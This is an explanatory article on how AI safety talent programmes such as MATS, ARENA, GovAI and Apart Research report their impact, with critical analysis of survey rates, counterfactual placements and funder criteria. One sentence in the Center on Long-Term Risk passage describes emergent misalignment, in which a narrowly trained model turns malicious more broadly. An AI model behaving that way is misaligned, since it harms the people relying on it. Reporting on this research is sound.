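# Impact reports and self-critical retrospectives by AI safety organisations

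## What the reports contain and who reads them

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many organisations in the field are non-profits funded by grants, and many of them publish impact reports, which describe what they produced over some period and the effects they say it had. A retrospective is a similar document that looks back at one programme, cohort or year, and usually covers what went wrong and what will change. Organisations use both names loosely, and no common standard sets what either document must contain.

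A good share of these documents come from talent programmes, which are courses, bootcamps or fellowships that aim to bring people into AI safety work or advance those already in it. A course may take a few hours a week online, while a fellowship typically supports people for some months while they do a supervised research project. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes, according to the 2026 audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. The return on that money is hard to judge, because the programmes' main effect is on their participants, who do most of their important work later and elsewhere.

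### From activities to counterfactual impact

In this invented example, a fellowship admits a software engineer called Ines. The programme's activities are giving her a stipend, a desk and a weekly meeting with a mentor. She co-writes a paper and finishes the fellowship. The paper and the trained fellow are the programme's outputs, the things it directly produced. Seven months later, an AI company hires her for its safety team. That is an outcome, something that happens afterwards, and the programme will record it as a placement, meaning that an alumnus has taken a job or research position. The programme decides whether a PhD place or a six-month contract would also count.

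Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Ines applied with five years of engineering experience, and the company had already interviewed her once. If the fellowship had turned her down, she might have got the same job half a year later, in which case the fellowship added half a year of her work to the field rather than a whole career. The company also had only one vacancy, and without Ines it would have hired the runner-up. If the runner-up was nearly as good, the field gained little from the company hiring Ines instead.

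Now take her whole cohort: 40 fellows, at a total cost of $1.2 million, of whom 24 have AI safety jobs a year later. The placement rate is 60%, and each placement cost $50,000. But suppose 18 of the 24 would have found such jobs anyway. Then

counterfactual placements = 24 − 18 = 6

and each of those six cost $200,000. The other 18 are a selection effect, a good result that comes from whom the programme admitted and not from what it did for them. Nobody can observe the 18 directly. An evaluator can estimate it with a comparison group, that is, similar people who did not take part (applicants who narrowly missed a place, for instance), by setting their outcomes beside those of the fellows. Asking Ines what she would have done otherwise is much cheaper, but she may not know.

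Even the figure of 24 is less reliable than it looks if it comes from a survey. If 30 of the 40 fellows answered and 24 of those reported jobs in AI safety, the programme could truthfully announce that 80% of respondents work in the field. The rate for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 60%, if none of the ten who didn't answer has such a job, to 85%, if all of them do.

### Four kinds of document

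A research institute's annual report covers the whole organisation, with talent work as one chapter. One example is GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, published on 24 March 2026. GovAI studies AI policy and runs fellowships in London and Washington. Most of the report's figures measure activity and output. The research team grew from 11 to 17, spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million, and applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000. The three-month fellowship took 81 people, up 125% on the year before, and 15 researchers held one-year visiting posts. The report also lists the year's papers, events, and advisory work for governments and AI companies. The counts don't show whether any of this work changed those governments' or companies' decisions.

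The only real outcome figure for careers is that about 60% of former fellows hold lasting jobs in AI governance twelve months after finishing. This figure is stricter than it may seem because it has a fixed date and GovAI accounts for the remaining fellows, who are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. Those other fields include AI safety outside governance, so a programme with a wider definition of success would report a higher percentage for the same people. The figure comes without the number of alumni it is based on or any estimate of how many would have reached such roles anyway. Selection could have a large effect, since there are roughly 220 applications for every fellow.

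The report's smaller numbers also need careful reading. Sixteen people completed a part-time policy course, and 90% of those who answered the closing survey would strongly recommend it. If the percentage is exact, nine out of ten respondents said this and six people did not answer, because no other combination fits a group of that size. The director's note gives 74 fellows for the year, but the talent chapter gives 81. The difference may have an ordinary explanation, and the planned growth of "nearly 25%", to about 100 fellows in 2026, fits the higher number.

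The table of contents lists no section on failures, and the chapters on research, talent and policy go straight from "Progress in 2025" to "Ambitions for 2026". The closest thing to an admission of a shortcoming is the statement that GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which implies that it made earlier decisions about selection and career support without one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI outcomes that would involve suffering on a vast scale, combines its annual review with a fundraising appeal. Its review of 2025 asks for $400,000 in the second sentence. The review describes the group's research more than it counts outputs. One theme is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious more generally, and the review cites follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic. These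 studies are better evidence of influence than a count of papers because they show that other researchers chose to work on the idea. The review highlights one result from the group's summer fellowship, a single hire to its own staff.

Yet this appeal is the more candid of the two documents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of the two successors left in August. The Center writes that the departures significantly affected its community building and that it "deprioritized" much of that work. It then says it will hire a community coordinator in 2026. The admission is real, but it also helps the appeal, because donations can pay for new staff.

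A report on one cohort can describe each participant's experience in more detail. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, on the follow-on phase of a research fellowship, draws on an exit survey of 16 scholars and on surveys and interviews with 18 about five months later. An organisation can also commission an outside assessment. AI Safety Camp, a programme founded in 2018, commissioned one from the research consultancy Arb. Outsiders have less reason to flatter the organisation, though it still pays them. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, wrote as a donor on the funding site Manifund that he knew of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organisations, and he partly funded a project to produce some.

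### What funders need

To choose between grants, a funder needs figures that are comparable across applicants, ideally the cost of each additional person or result. Funders also have little time. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, and had regularly seen plausible proposals there wait too long or fail because nobody had time to examine them. The shortage of time is likely to get worse. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's AI teams wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, and that very few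 advisers can vet where it should go.

A programme's count of its own alumni can become part of a funder's case for its own judgement. To show that early grants succeeded, Hazell quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on MATS, which began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger does write "report", which makes the source of the figure clear. Kairos, another organisation that trains people for the field, raised $50 million on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*.

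People disagree about how funders weigh such evidence. In June 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, had run out of money, argued that the main AI safety funders judge grants informally and by instinct. Green-Lowe had earlier spent five years refereeing public grants for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against a written rubric and anyone could see the scores. The AI safety funders sent rejections with no scores or benchmarks. For example, Open Philanthropy cited doubts about the group's counterfactual impact and political skill but did not say how it had measured either.

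One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, replied to Green-Lowe that no functional fund has formalised criteria, and that theirs deliberately employs people with different principles. Another said that correct cost-effectiveness estimates are so hard to make that funders mostly have to rely on their best guess. A third objection was that explicit targets encourage padding, because advocates scored on meetings with Congress will hold hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and can overrule the total score when it is misleading.

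Green-Lowe had lost out under the grantmaking process being criticised, and it would be too strong to say that the process has no criteria. The Long-Term Future Fund has its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and sets a threshold. The ARM Fund, which finances work on AI risk, lists track record and theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to a safer outcome) among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. But a list of factors doesn't show how much each one counts, so the narrower charge that the funds don't give weights holds up. This affects impact reports because a programme that doesn't know which figure will decide its grant has every reason to publish all the favourable ones.

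Applicants' own records are part of the problem. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reviews a funding round for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The round covered every cause the funder supports, most heavily global health, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety. It drew 474 applications, of which 111 reached a second stage and 28 won grants, worth about $13 million in all. For the most common type of grantee, career-advising and fellowship programmes linked to effective altruism, the funder explicitly compared career transitions per unit of budget with a fixed bar, which is close to what Green-Lowe was asking for. Yet Coefficient Giving also "saw a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and is considering a project to set clearer standards. Without such standards, a ratio of transitions to dollars will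 partly reflect how each applicant counts. The same caution applies to the round's estimated social return of about $5,500 per dollar, which the funder itself calls early and uncertain.

The call for applications, *Request for proposals*, warned that the funder could not give rejected organisations individual feedback, so they will not have learned which of their numbers the funder found unconvincing.

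### What applicants and staff need

An applicant wants to know how the programme worked out for people like her. A rate for all alumni combines recent graduates with people twenty years into a profession, whose prospects may be very different. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. GovAI's 60% figure is of limited use to someone in that position without a breakdown by career stage. She would also want to know what happened to similar people who spent the three months differently.

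Ines's interests differ from the funder's in how much they value a job placement. If the fellowship gets her a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have had, it has served her well, but the funder has gained almost nothing for its money.

Staff need to know what to change. Specific details, such as which mentors stopped replying, which week of the curriculum lost people, or why two fellows left early, help them more than an average satisfaction score. GovAI plans to use its alumni database in this way to revise its outreach, selection and career support. Such details are most useful when stated bluntly, and some concern people whom a programme should not name in public.

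### One document for all three

An organisation that writes a single public document for all these readers has to decide whether to include a sentence like "a third of our mentor matches failed". Staff need this information and applicants would welcome it, but a funder may compare the report with a rival's that contains nothing similar. Without a common reporting standard, the funder cannot tell whether the rival had better mentors or left out its failures. The programme that disclosed its failures may then lose the grant, in which case it will probably disclose less in its next report.

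Reports can favour good news without anyone lying. Hazell found the great majority of people who dealt with a grantmaker relatively honest. An honest author still chooses which cohort to feature, whether to calculate percentages from respondents or from all participants, and which alumni to mention. GovAI's director names Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as destinations of its alumni. Those are real results, but the list doesn't show what share of alumni went on to such places.

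Larger organisations have the same freedom. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) promises the public "an honest accounting" every year against the AI company's charter, under five headings such as "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Experts interviewed in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) point out that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to humanity.

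Funders can be candid more easily than organisations that have to apply for money. Coefficient Giving reports that it had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25%, and that it had misjudged the size, quality and shape of the whole sector. A grantee that had misjudged its own field so badly would hesitate to publish the fact. A funder can also pay for evaluation as well as for the programme itself. One grant in the careers round went to the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries, to study the scheme's long-term effects on their careers and on the institutions they joined.

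## The MATS retrospectives and alumni survey

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a fellowship that matches people who want to do AI safety research with established researchers, who mentor them through a project. Coefficient Giving's chief executive quoted a figure about its alumni to show that early grants had succeeded. Fellows currently work for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow housing, meals, travel, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing.

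MATS has published retrospectives on individual cohorts and a survey of alumni from its first four programmes. The cohort retrospectives mostly record what participants and mentors thought as the programme ended, and only the follow-ups cover careers.

### Ratings at the end of a cohort

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, describes a cohort of 60 "scholars", as MATS then called its fellows, working under 15 mentors. MATS had received 461 applications. The scholars rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.9 out of 10 on average, and nobody answered below 6.

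Some of the other questions came closer to measuring the programme's counterfactual effect, which a satisfaction score can't do. Asked what they might have done that summer without MATS, half the scholars chose independent research, 46% chose studying on their own and 41% chose a job at a tech company (they could pick several answers). In an optional survey, 17 of them compared that alternative with the programme. Nine thought they would have spent the time "somewhat less usefully", and the other eight "much less usefully". However, 43 scholars didn't take part, and people who have just finished a programme they competed to enter are unlikely to say that they would have spent the time more usefully elsewhere.

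The authors measured technical skill only at the end, by asking scholars how much they had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had. The average was 7.2 out of 10. For knowledge of other organisations' research, they asked the same question at the start and the end, and the average rose by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale. The second method doesn't require scholars to imagine an alternative summer, but it still lacks a comparison group. Someone who spent those two months reading alone would probably have learned something too.

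Some averages depend heavily on one or two people. MATS offered scholars one-to-one coaching and asked those who used it how large a grant they would have accepted instead. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median $750. One scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. If about 30 people answered, as the totals for a neighbouring question imply, leaving that scholar out would lower the mean to around $2,450. Rocket and colleagues published both the mean and the median, so the skew is easy to see. The mean alone would have made the coaching look about five times as valuable to the typical scholar as it was.

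### The argument over mentors' scores

The retrospective's summary stated that mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of scholars. Readers challenged this on LessWrong, an online forum with much AI safety discussion. One objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure might mean that 6% of scholars had failed rather than that 94% had succeeded. Another thought the results were good but felt the summary was trying to "oversell" them. A MATS mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and had felt bad giving anything higher unless the case was obvious.

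In its replies MATS supplied the top of the distribution, with 28% of projects rated 9 and 18% rated 10. It also supplied a net promoter score of 38%. This is a measure that companies use to summarise customer surveys. Customers say on a ten-point scale how likely they are to recommend a product, and the company calculates

net promoter score = % who answer 9 or 10 − % who answer 6 or below

Answers of 7 and 8 count in the total but belong to neither the high nor the low group. The score ranges from −100 to +100, so "38%" is not a percentage of any group of people. With 46% of projects rated 9 or 10, a score of 38 implies that about 8% were rated 6 or below. The summary's own figure implies 6%, but the difference may come from rounding.

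The 38 measured how strongly mentors supported a scholar's research continuing, not whether they would recommend MATS. A rating of 10 meant that they would be very disappointed if the research stopped, 5 that they were unsure, and 1 that they would be fine with it stopping. MATS applied the customer-survey formula to those ratings. The programme itself received a score of 69 from scholars.

| Question in the Summer 2023 surveys | Who answered | Average out of 10 | Net promoter score |
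|---|---|---|---|
| Would you recommend MATS? | Scholars | 8.9 | 69 |
| Do you support this scholar's research continuing? | Mentors | 8.1 | 38 |
| How do you rate your mentor? | Scholars | 8.0 | 29 |
| Would you recommend the coaching? | Scholars who used it | 7.9 | 28 |
| How valuable was the introductory course? | Scholars | 6.8 | −18 |

The gap between the programme and its introductory course is 2.1 points by average score and 87 points by net promoter score, even though both figures come from the same answers. On the mentors' scale, a 7 lies between "unsure" and "very disappointed", so it indicates mild support rather than neutrality. The first critic therefore went a little too far, but choosing 7 as the cut-off did produce a flattering headline. The scores would be hard to compare with any cut-off, because mentors have different standards and some did not answer.

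MATS responded well to the criticism, correcting a graph that had cut off the scores of 10 and adding mentors' ratings of scholars' skill, knowledge and judgement, which it had omitted to save space. It gave a less complete answer to a reader who asked which scholars and research it considered best. This reader suspected that one to five scholars accounted for most of the cohort's impact. MATS agreed that this was plausible and said it needed 3 to 12 months after a programme to judge. If the suspicion is correct, an average over 60 people is a poor measure of the cohort's value. Another reader, who was estimating the cost-effectiveness of several projects, asked for the summer's total cost, which the retrospective does not include.

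### What MATS changed

The list of lessons at the end is blunter than the summary. Rocket and colleagues expected that some scholars would never do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and thought a better application process could have identified these people. They also thought 23 seminars were too many given the low attendance. At least once, a sizeable fraction of the cohort didn't know about an imminent deadline.

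MATS acted on much of this in its next programme, which took 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24. It held 12 seminars with guest speakers and bought programming tests to screen applicants, though it had the budget to test only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. It also replaced the introductory course with a weekly discussion of AI strategy. About a quarter of the summer scholars had never attended the course's discussion groups, but more than half of the winter scholars would have preferred fewer strategy sessions.

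After that winter, MATS planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors and to reduce its share of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. MATS reported having done both by its Winter 2025 programme. These changes suggest that MATS's own staff use the retrospectives, although details such as the number of seminars are of little use to a funder.

The clearest case of a survey changing the programme is the stipend. In summer 2023 scholars received $40 an hour. Alumni then told MATS that they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have come for nothing. For the winter MATS paid $30, which would have satisfied 85% of those alumni, and it estimated that the lower rate let it take about 18 more scholars. MATS also pointed out that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. Alumni also knew by then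 how much they had gained from the programme, which applicants have to guess. MATS had heard of one person whom the lower rate deterred, but there may have been others. The 2026 stipend works out at about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, so the rate has hardly changed since the cut.

A later alumni survey repeated the question, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* treats this as a sign of a selection effect. The survey report gives the Summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, which appears to be a mistake. At $40 an hour it would have been about $6,400, and $4,800 is the rate after the cut.

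### Scholars who stayed on

Thirty-six of the winter scholars continued into a four-month extension in 2024. About five months after it ended, MATS heard from 18 of them. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, and three (17%) had no paid position, which MATS called "a partial failure of our offboarding processes". It blamed a shortage of jobs relative to researchers, as well as scholars' weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill. It proposed to identify at-risk scholars earlier and give them career coaching.

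Most of the extension scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and managed it. One person did join such a company, but in a technical job outside safety. This is useful for applicants to know, and recruitment material seldom includes anything like it.

The percentages rest on very few people. Half the cohort did not answer, so the number without employment could be anything from 3 of 36 (8%) to 21 of 36 (58%). The publication figures seem to conflict. According to the summary, 75% of scholars published their results in some form, "of which 57%" had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the cohort. A later passage gives 57% as the share of the total cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. Both can be right only if the two passages count different things.

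### The alumni survey

In October 2024 MATS published its broadest account of alumni careers, based on a survey of participants from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups together for its headline figure of 78%.

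The combined figure covers people in very different circumstances. "Independently" could describe a researcher with a two-year grant or one living on savings between applications. One alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference. About half of the respondents had a position at an organisation, which is closest to what most readers would understand by a placement.

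More than half of the alumni did not answer. A response rate of 46% from 72 people implies that there were about 157 alumni, and 78% of 72 is 56 people. The share of all alumni in alignment work therefore has these limits:

lowest, if none of the 85 others is in alignment work: 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

highest, if all of them are: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

The true share probably lies between these two limits. If non-respondents worked in alignment at half the rate of respondents, the overall share would be about 57%. The true share is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from an old fellowship. But busy researchers ignore surveys too, and the data don't show how far below 78% the share is.

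The same caution applies to publications. During or since MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 31% to 85%. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45%. These posts can contain serious research, but nobody has to review them before they appear, and a count of publications gives them the same weight as conference papers.

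MATS asked whether the publications would have existed without the programme, and 78% of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. (The figure for alignment work is also 78%, by coincidence.) Pooling the two answers removes most of the information. Suppose that "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means 70%. About 16% of the publications would then owe their existence to MATS if everyone in the pool had answered "possibly", and about 55% if everyone had answered "probably". MATS must have had the separate counts and could have reported them in one more line.

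The alumni survey's other figures on publications are more modest and easier to interpret. One in ten respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Only 8% thought the programme had made the quality of their work "much higher".

Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% (at most 25 people) accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills. These last two figures are participants' own opinions about the programme's effect.

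Founders may be better placed to judge. Some respondents had started organisations, and MATS quotes one as saying that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". A founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, said it was "very hard to say" but guessed that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, more than a year later. The second founder could also have given MATS full credit but didn't, which is a good reason to take the answers seriously. A few new organisations could also matter more than the average career, as the reader of the 2023 retrospective had suspected, but four named founding cases are too few to support a rate.

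### Harm and the erratum

MATS also asked alumni whether it had worsened any of the outcomes they reported, such as a job offer or a publication. Many said no. MATS published seven critical replies. One person said they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said they had strained a relationship with a PhD supervisor. A third complained that a required research proposal and a five-minute talk had taken time from research. The harshest critic called the experience "slightly negative" overall because it had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement.

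Few programmes publish comments like these, but MATS doesn't state how many critical replies it received, so readers can't calculate a rate. The question also only covers harm to outcomes that a respondent has already listed, so it could miss people whom MATS discouraged from the field altogether. They may have had no outcome to list, or may not have answered the survey.

Work on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful, could count as harm by MATS's own standards. The report first put 7% of respondents in this category, but MATS later corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person in 72. Of the five alumni originally counted, two had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the survey's scope. Two others were in scope but first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the statistics. Adding these two late respondents gives 3 of 74,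 or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also answered late.

MATS described all three people anyway. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and one of them also did alignment work. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. The correction is defensible, and MATS explained it fully. Still, two of the three answered late, which slightly suggests that the first 72 respondents may not be typical of everyone else.

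In the comments, a reader asked what share of alumni worked at AI companies in any role. MATS replied that safety staff at these companies had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had chosen capabilities as well. It added that it was looking up where every alumnus worked, since this is usually public, and would share the results separately.

### The 80% figure in 2026

MATS gave newer figures in its call for summer 2026 applications, writing that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In the version it sent to an academic mailing list, MATS limited the 80% to alumni who graduated before 2025. The percentage may therefore not apply to all 446 fellows MATS counts over four years. A reader who saw only the post could reasonably assume that it does and conclude that some 357 of them are in the field.

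The limit is sensible because about three-quarters of fellows go on to the extension, and a count that included recent graduates would mix people in lasting jobs with people whom MATS still pays. But when the limit is left out, the figure appears to cover all 446. Coefficient Giving's chief executive used a third wording, "over 80%" in full-time work.

The change from 78% to 80% is not evidence of progress, because the two figures measure different things. The 78% covers alignment work among the 46% of alumni who answered a survey, while the 80% also includes security work and is reported without a method or sample size. If MATS did finish looking up every alumnus, the 80% would be far better evidence than the 78% because it would not depend on who answers a survey, though it would still not measure counterfactual impact.

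In a comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Ryan Kidd defended the programme's methods with figures from the 2024 survey and wrote that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. That analysis does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. MATS has since published an analysis of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, which covers the skills employers look for and does not follow alumni.

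## ARENA, Apart Research and BlueDot: three ways of counting success

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programmers the machine-learning skills they would need for a research project, whereas MATS fellows start on one straight away. About 30 people at a time spend up to five weeks in a London office that many AI safety groups share. After an optional week on the basics, they spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), then a final week on a project of their own.

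ARENA judges each cohort by four criteria: whether it recruited strong participants, taught them the skills, integrated them into the AI safety community and sped up their careers. Most of the evidence comes from surveys at the start and on the last day. None of the criteria has a numerical target, and ARENA has declared each of its last five cohorts a success. But ARENA asks nearly the same questions every time, so readers can at least compare the cohorts.

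| Cohort | Participants | Applications | Enjoyment out of 10 | Full-time safety jobs confirmed by the end | Estimated weeks to learn the material alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | about 350 | 9.1 | 4 | 10.2 |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | about 350 | 9.3 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | about 280 | 8.9 | 4 | 10.8 |
| 7.0 (winter 2026) | 29 | about 370 | 9.7 | none reported | 9.4 |
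| 8.0 (early summer 2026) | 26 | 571 | 8.8 | 6 | 9.6 |

The drop in enjoyment from 9.3 for ARENA 5.0 to 8.9 for ARENA 6.0 means little. Eleven people in a group of 27 each giving one point less would account for it. ARENA described the structure of 6.0 as essentially identical to that of 5.0, and used the same words about 7.0, which scored 0.8 higher than 6.0. The score probably depends more on who attends than on the teaching.

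### Jobs that came before the course

The job counts barely measure ARENA's effect. Most of the eight people with confirmed jobs at the end of 5.0 already had their offers when they arrived, as ARENA points out, and came to prepare for the work. All six offers in 8.0 also predated the course. The fall from eight to four between 5.0 and 6.0 may therefore only mean that fewer people arrived with a job arranged.

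ARENA discloses this, yet it called the 8.0 results "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". It also described two people in that cohort as "counterfactual placements" because their hiring processes had begun through their time in the office, but neither had an offer yet. Among the 110 participants in the four cohorts from 5.0 to 8.0, ARENA explicitly traces only one job to the course, a part-time role in 6.0.

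Hiring takes months, so this isn't evidence that the course fails. On the last day of 8.0, another eight people were applying for jobs and five planned to. A follow-up survey six or twelve months later would be much more informative, but none of the five reports includes one.

ARENA has some better evidence that it hasn't published. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant who now manages research at MATS argued that the course works mainly as a signal to other programmes that someone is promising, and that the exercises add less than the selection does. Four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, had gone on to leading fellowships, and the critic suspected that they would have had a very good chance of getting in without it.

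JamesH, who helps to run ARENA, thought this was weak evidence, since it could equally mean that a structured course makes people better applicants. He added that ARENA had looked at what happened to applicants it turned down. Attending had an effect for people on the margin of acceptance, though he conceded that signalling might explain it. Even so, a comparison group like this is much better evidence than a last-day survey, and funders would learn more from the size of the effect, if ARENA published it, than from the job counts.

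### Confidence before and after

ARENA measures skills mainly by asking participants to rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the course and again at the end.

| Average self-rating | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
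| Evaluations | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

Confidence rose by between 2.4 and 3.6 points every time, so the rise is real and repeatable. It is harder to say whether skill rose by a similar amount, because people's idea of the scale changes as they learn. Someone might rate herself 4 at the start and 7 at the end, a gain of 3. If she now realises that she started at 2, the gain was 5, but if she really started at 5, it was only 2.

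ARENA reported that some participants in 6.0 raised this problem. For 7.0 it added a question about how accurate people's first ratings looked in hindsight, and the answers split about equally between too high, too low and accurate. In 8.0 most people thought their first ratings were roughly right, a significant minority thought they were too low, and two thought they were too high. If these later judgements are right, the gains for 8.0 are slightly overstated. ARENA could correct the average by asking everyone for a revised starting score, but a short practical test on the first and last days would be better.

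ARENA also interprets the starting scores inconsistently. It took 7.0's higher scores than earlier cohorts as a sign of an especially strong group, but when 8.0 began with lower scores, it suggested that the cohort's many academics from other fields were more aware of what they didn't know. Either explanation could be true, but if strong participants can also have low scores, the high scores in 7.0 are poor evidence of quality.

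Confidence ratings for specific tasks are easier to interpret, because a person can check them by trying the task. In ARENA 8.0, confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

The estimates of self-study time come closest to measuring counterfactual impact. Participants in 8.0 thought the four weeks of taught material would have taken them 9.6 weeks alone, so

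time saved = (9.6 − 4) × 26 people ≈ 146 weeks

or nearly three years of one person's work. The estimate is a guess by people who have just had a lot of help, and it assumes that they would have finished. One participant said the main benefit was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". For someone who would have given up in the second week, the time saved is the wrong measure.

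In both 5.0 and 8.0, the evaluations week produced the largest rise in confidence of the three subjects, 3.6 points. But participants in both cohorts thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, so attending saved them about a day and a half. Only one of the 26 people in 8.0 chose the week as their favourite part. Confidence seems to rise fastest where the material is easiest to learn, which is a good reason not to rank parts of a course by gains in confidence.

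### What ARENA promised to fix

ARENA has reported problems with its evaluations week since introducing it. After ARENA 4.0, it promised better code, clearer teaching and harder exercises. It promised improvements again after 5.0, and for 6.0 it rebuilt part of the material with software from the UK AI Security Institute. The estimated self-study time for the week has gone from 1.6 weeks to 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and back to 1.3, and participants in 8.0 still found the exercises less polished than the rest.

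ARENA did better on other promises. People in 4.0 had complained of getting only a month's notice, and later cohorts got about six weeks. After 5.0 ARENA was planning new material on AI control, which it introduced a year later in 8.0 and which was well received. After 6.0 it said it would house everyone in one building within about 20 minutes of the office. It did so for 7.0, and the housing got very good reviews, but in 8.0 the journey took 40 minutes and the rooms had no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

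Some of ARENA's plans disappear from its later reports without explanation. After 4.0, ARENA wanted to help participants turn their final projects into publications. The next report describes careers talks in the project week but doesn't mention publishing. ARENA also stopped mentioning the lecture recordings and the technical governance course that it had planned after 5.0. It may have been right to drop some of these plans, but it could have said so in one line.

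The reports also reuse text, which introduces errors. One passage on 6.0 gives the starting scores from 5.0, and another calls a teaching score of 8.7 the highest yet, shortly before noting that 5.0 had scored 9.3. The 7.0 report gives 6.0's enjoyment score as 8.7 instead of 8.9, which slightly overstates the improvement. These errors don't change the overall findings.

### Apart Research's funnel

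Apart Research recruits much more widely. It runs weekend hackathons, mostly online, in which teams work on an AI safety problem and submit a report. The most promising participants go on to the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks developing a research proposal, and then to a four-to-six-month fellowship intended to produce a published paper. Apart measures its success by the number of people and papers, while ARENA rates its cohorts by how participants feel.

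| Apart's totals | Appeal for funds, 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathon participants | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| Hackathons | 42 | 45 |
| Reports submitted | not given | 485 |
| People supported in the Studio | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | 26 | 30 |

Apart updated some of these figures more thoroughly than others. It reported running five hackathons since June, but its reported total rose by only three. It also announced new papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but its count of peer-reviewed papers stayed at 22.

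Dividing the November totals gives

reports per participant = 485 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 1 in 10

fellows per participant = 105 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 2%

papers per fellow = 22 ÷ 105 ≈ 1 in 5

placements per fellow = 30 ÷ 105 ≈ 29%

The counts may cover different people, so these are not success rates. Teams write the reports, so far more than a tenth of participants probably contributed to one. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* states that 25 of the 33 people who attended at that site submitted a report. Somebody who attends three hackathons may also count as three participants. Papers usually have several authors, so more than one fellow in five may have published.

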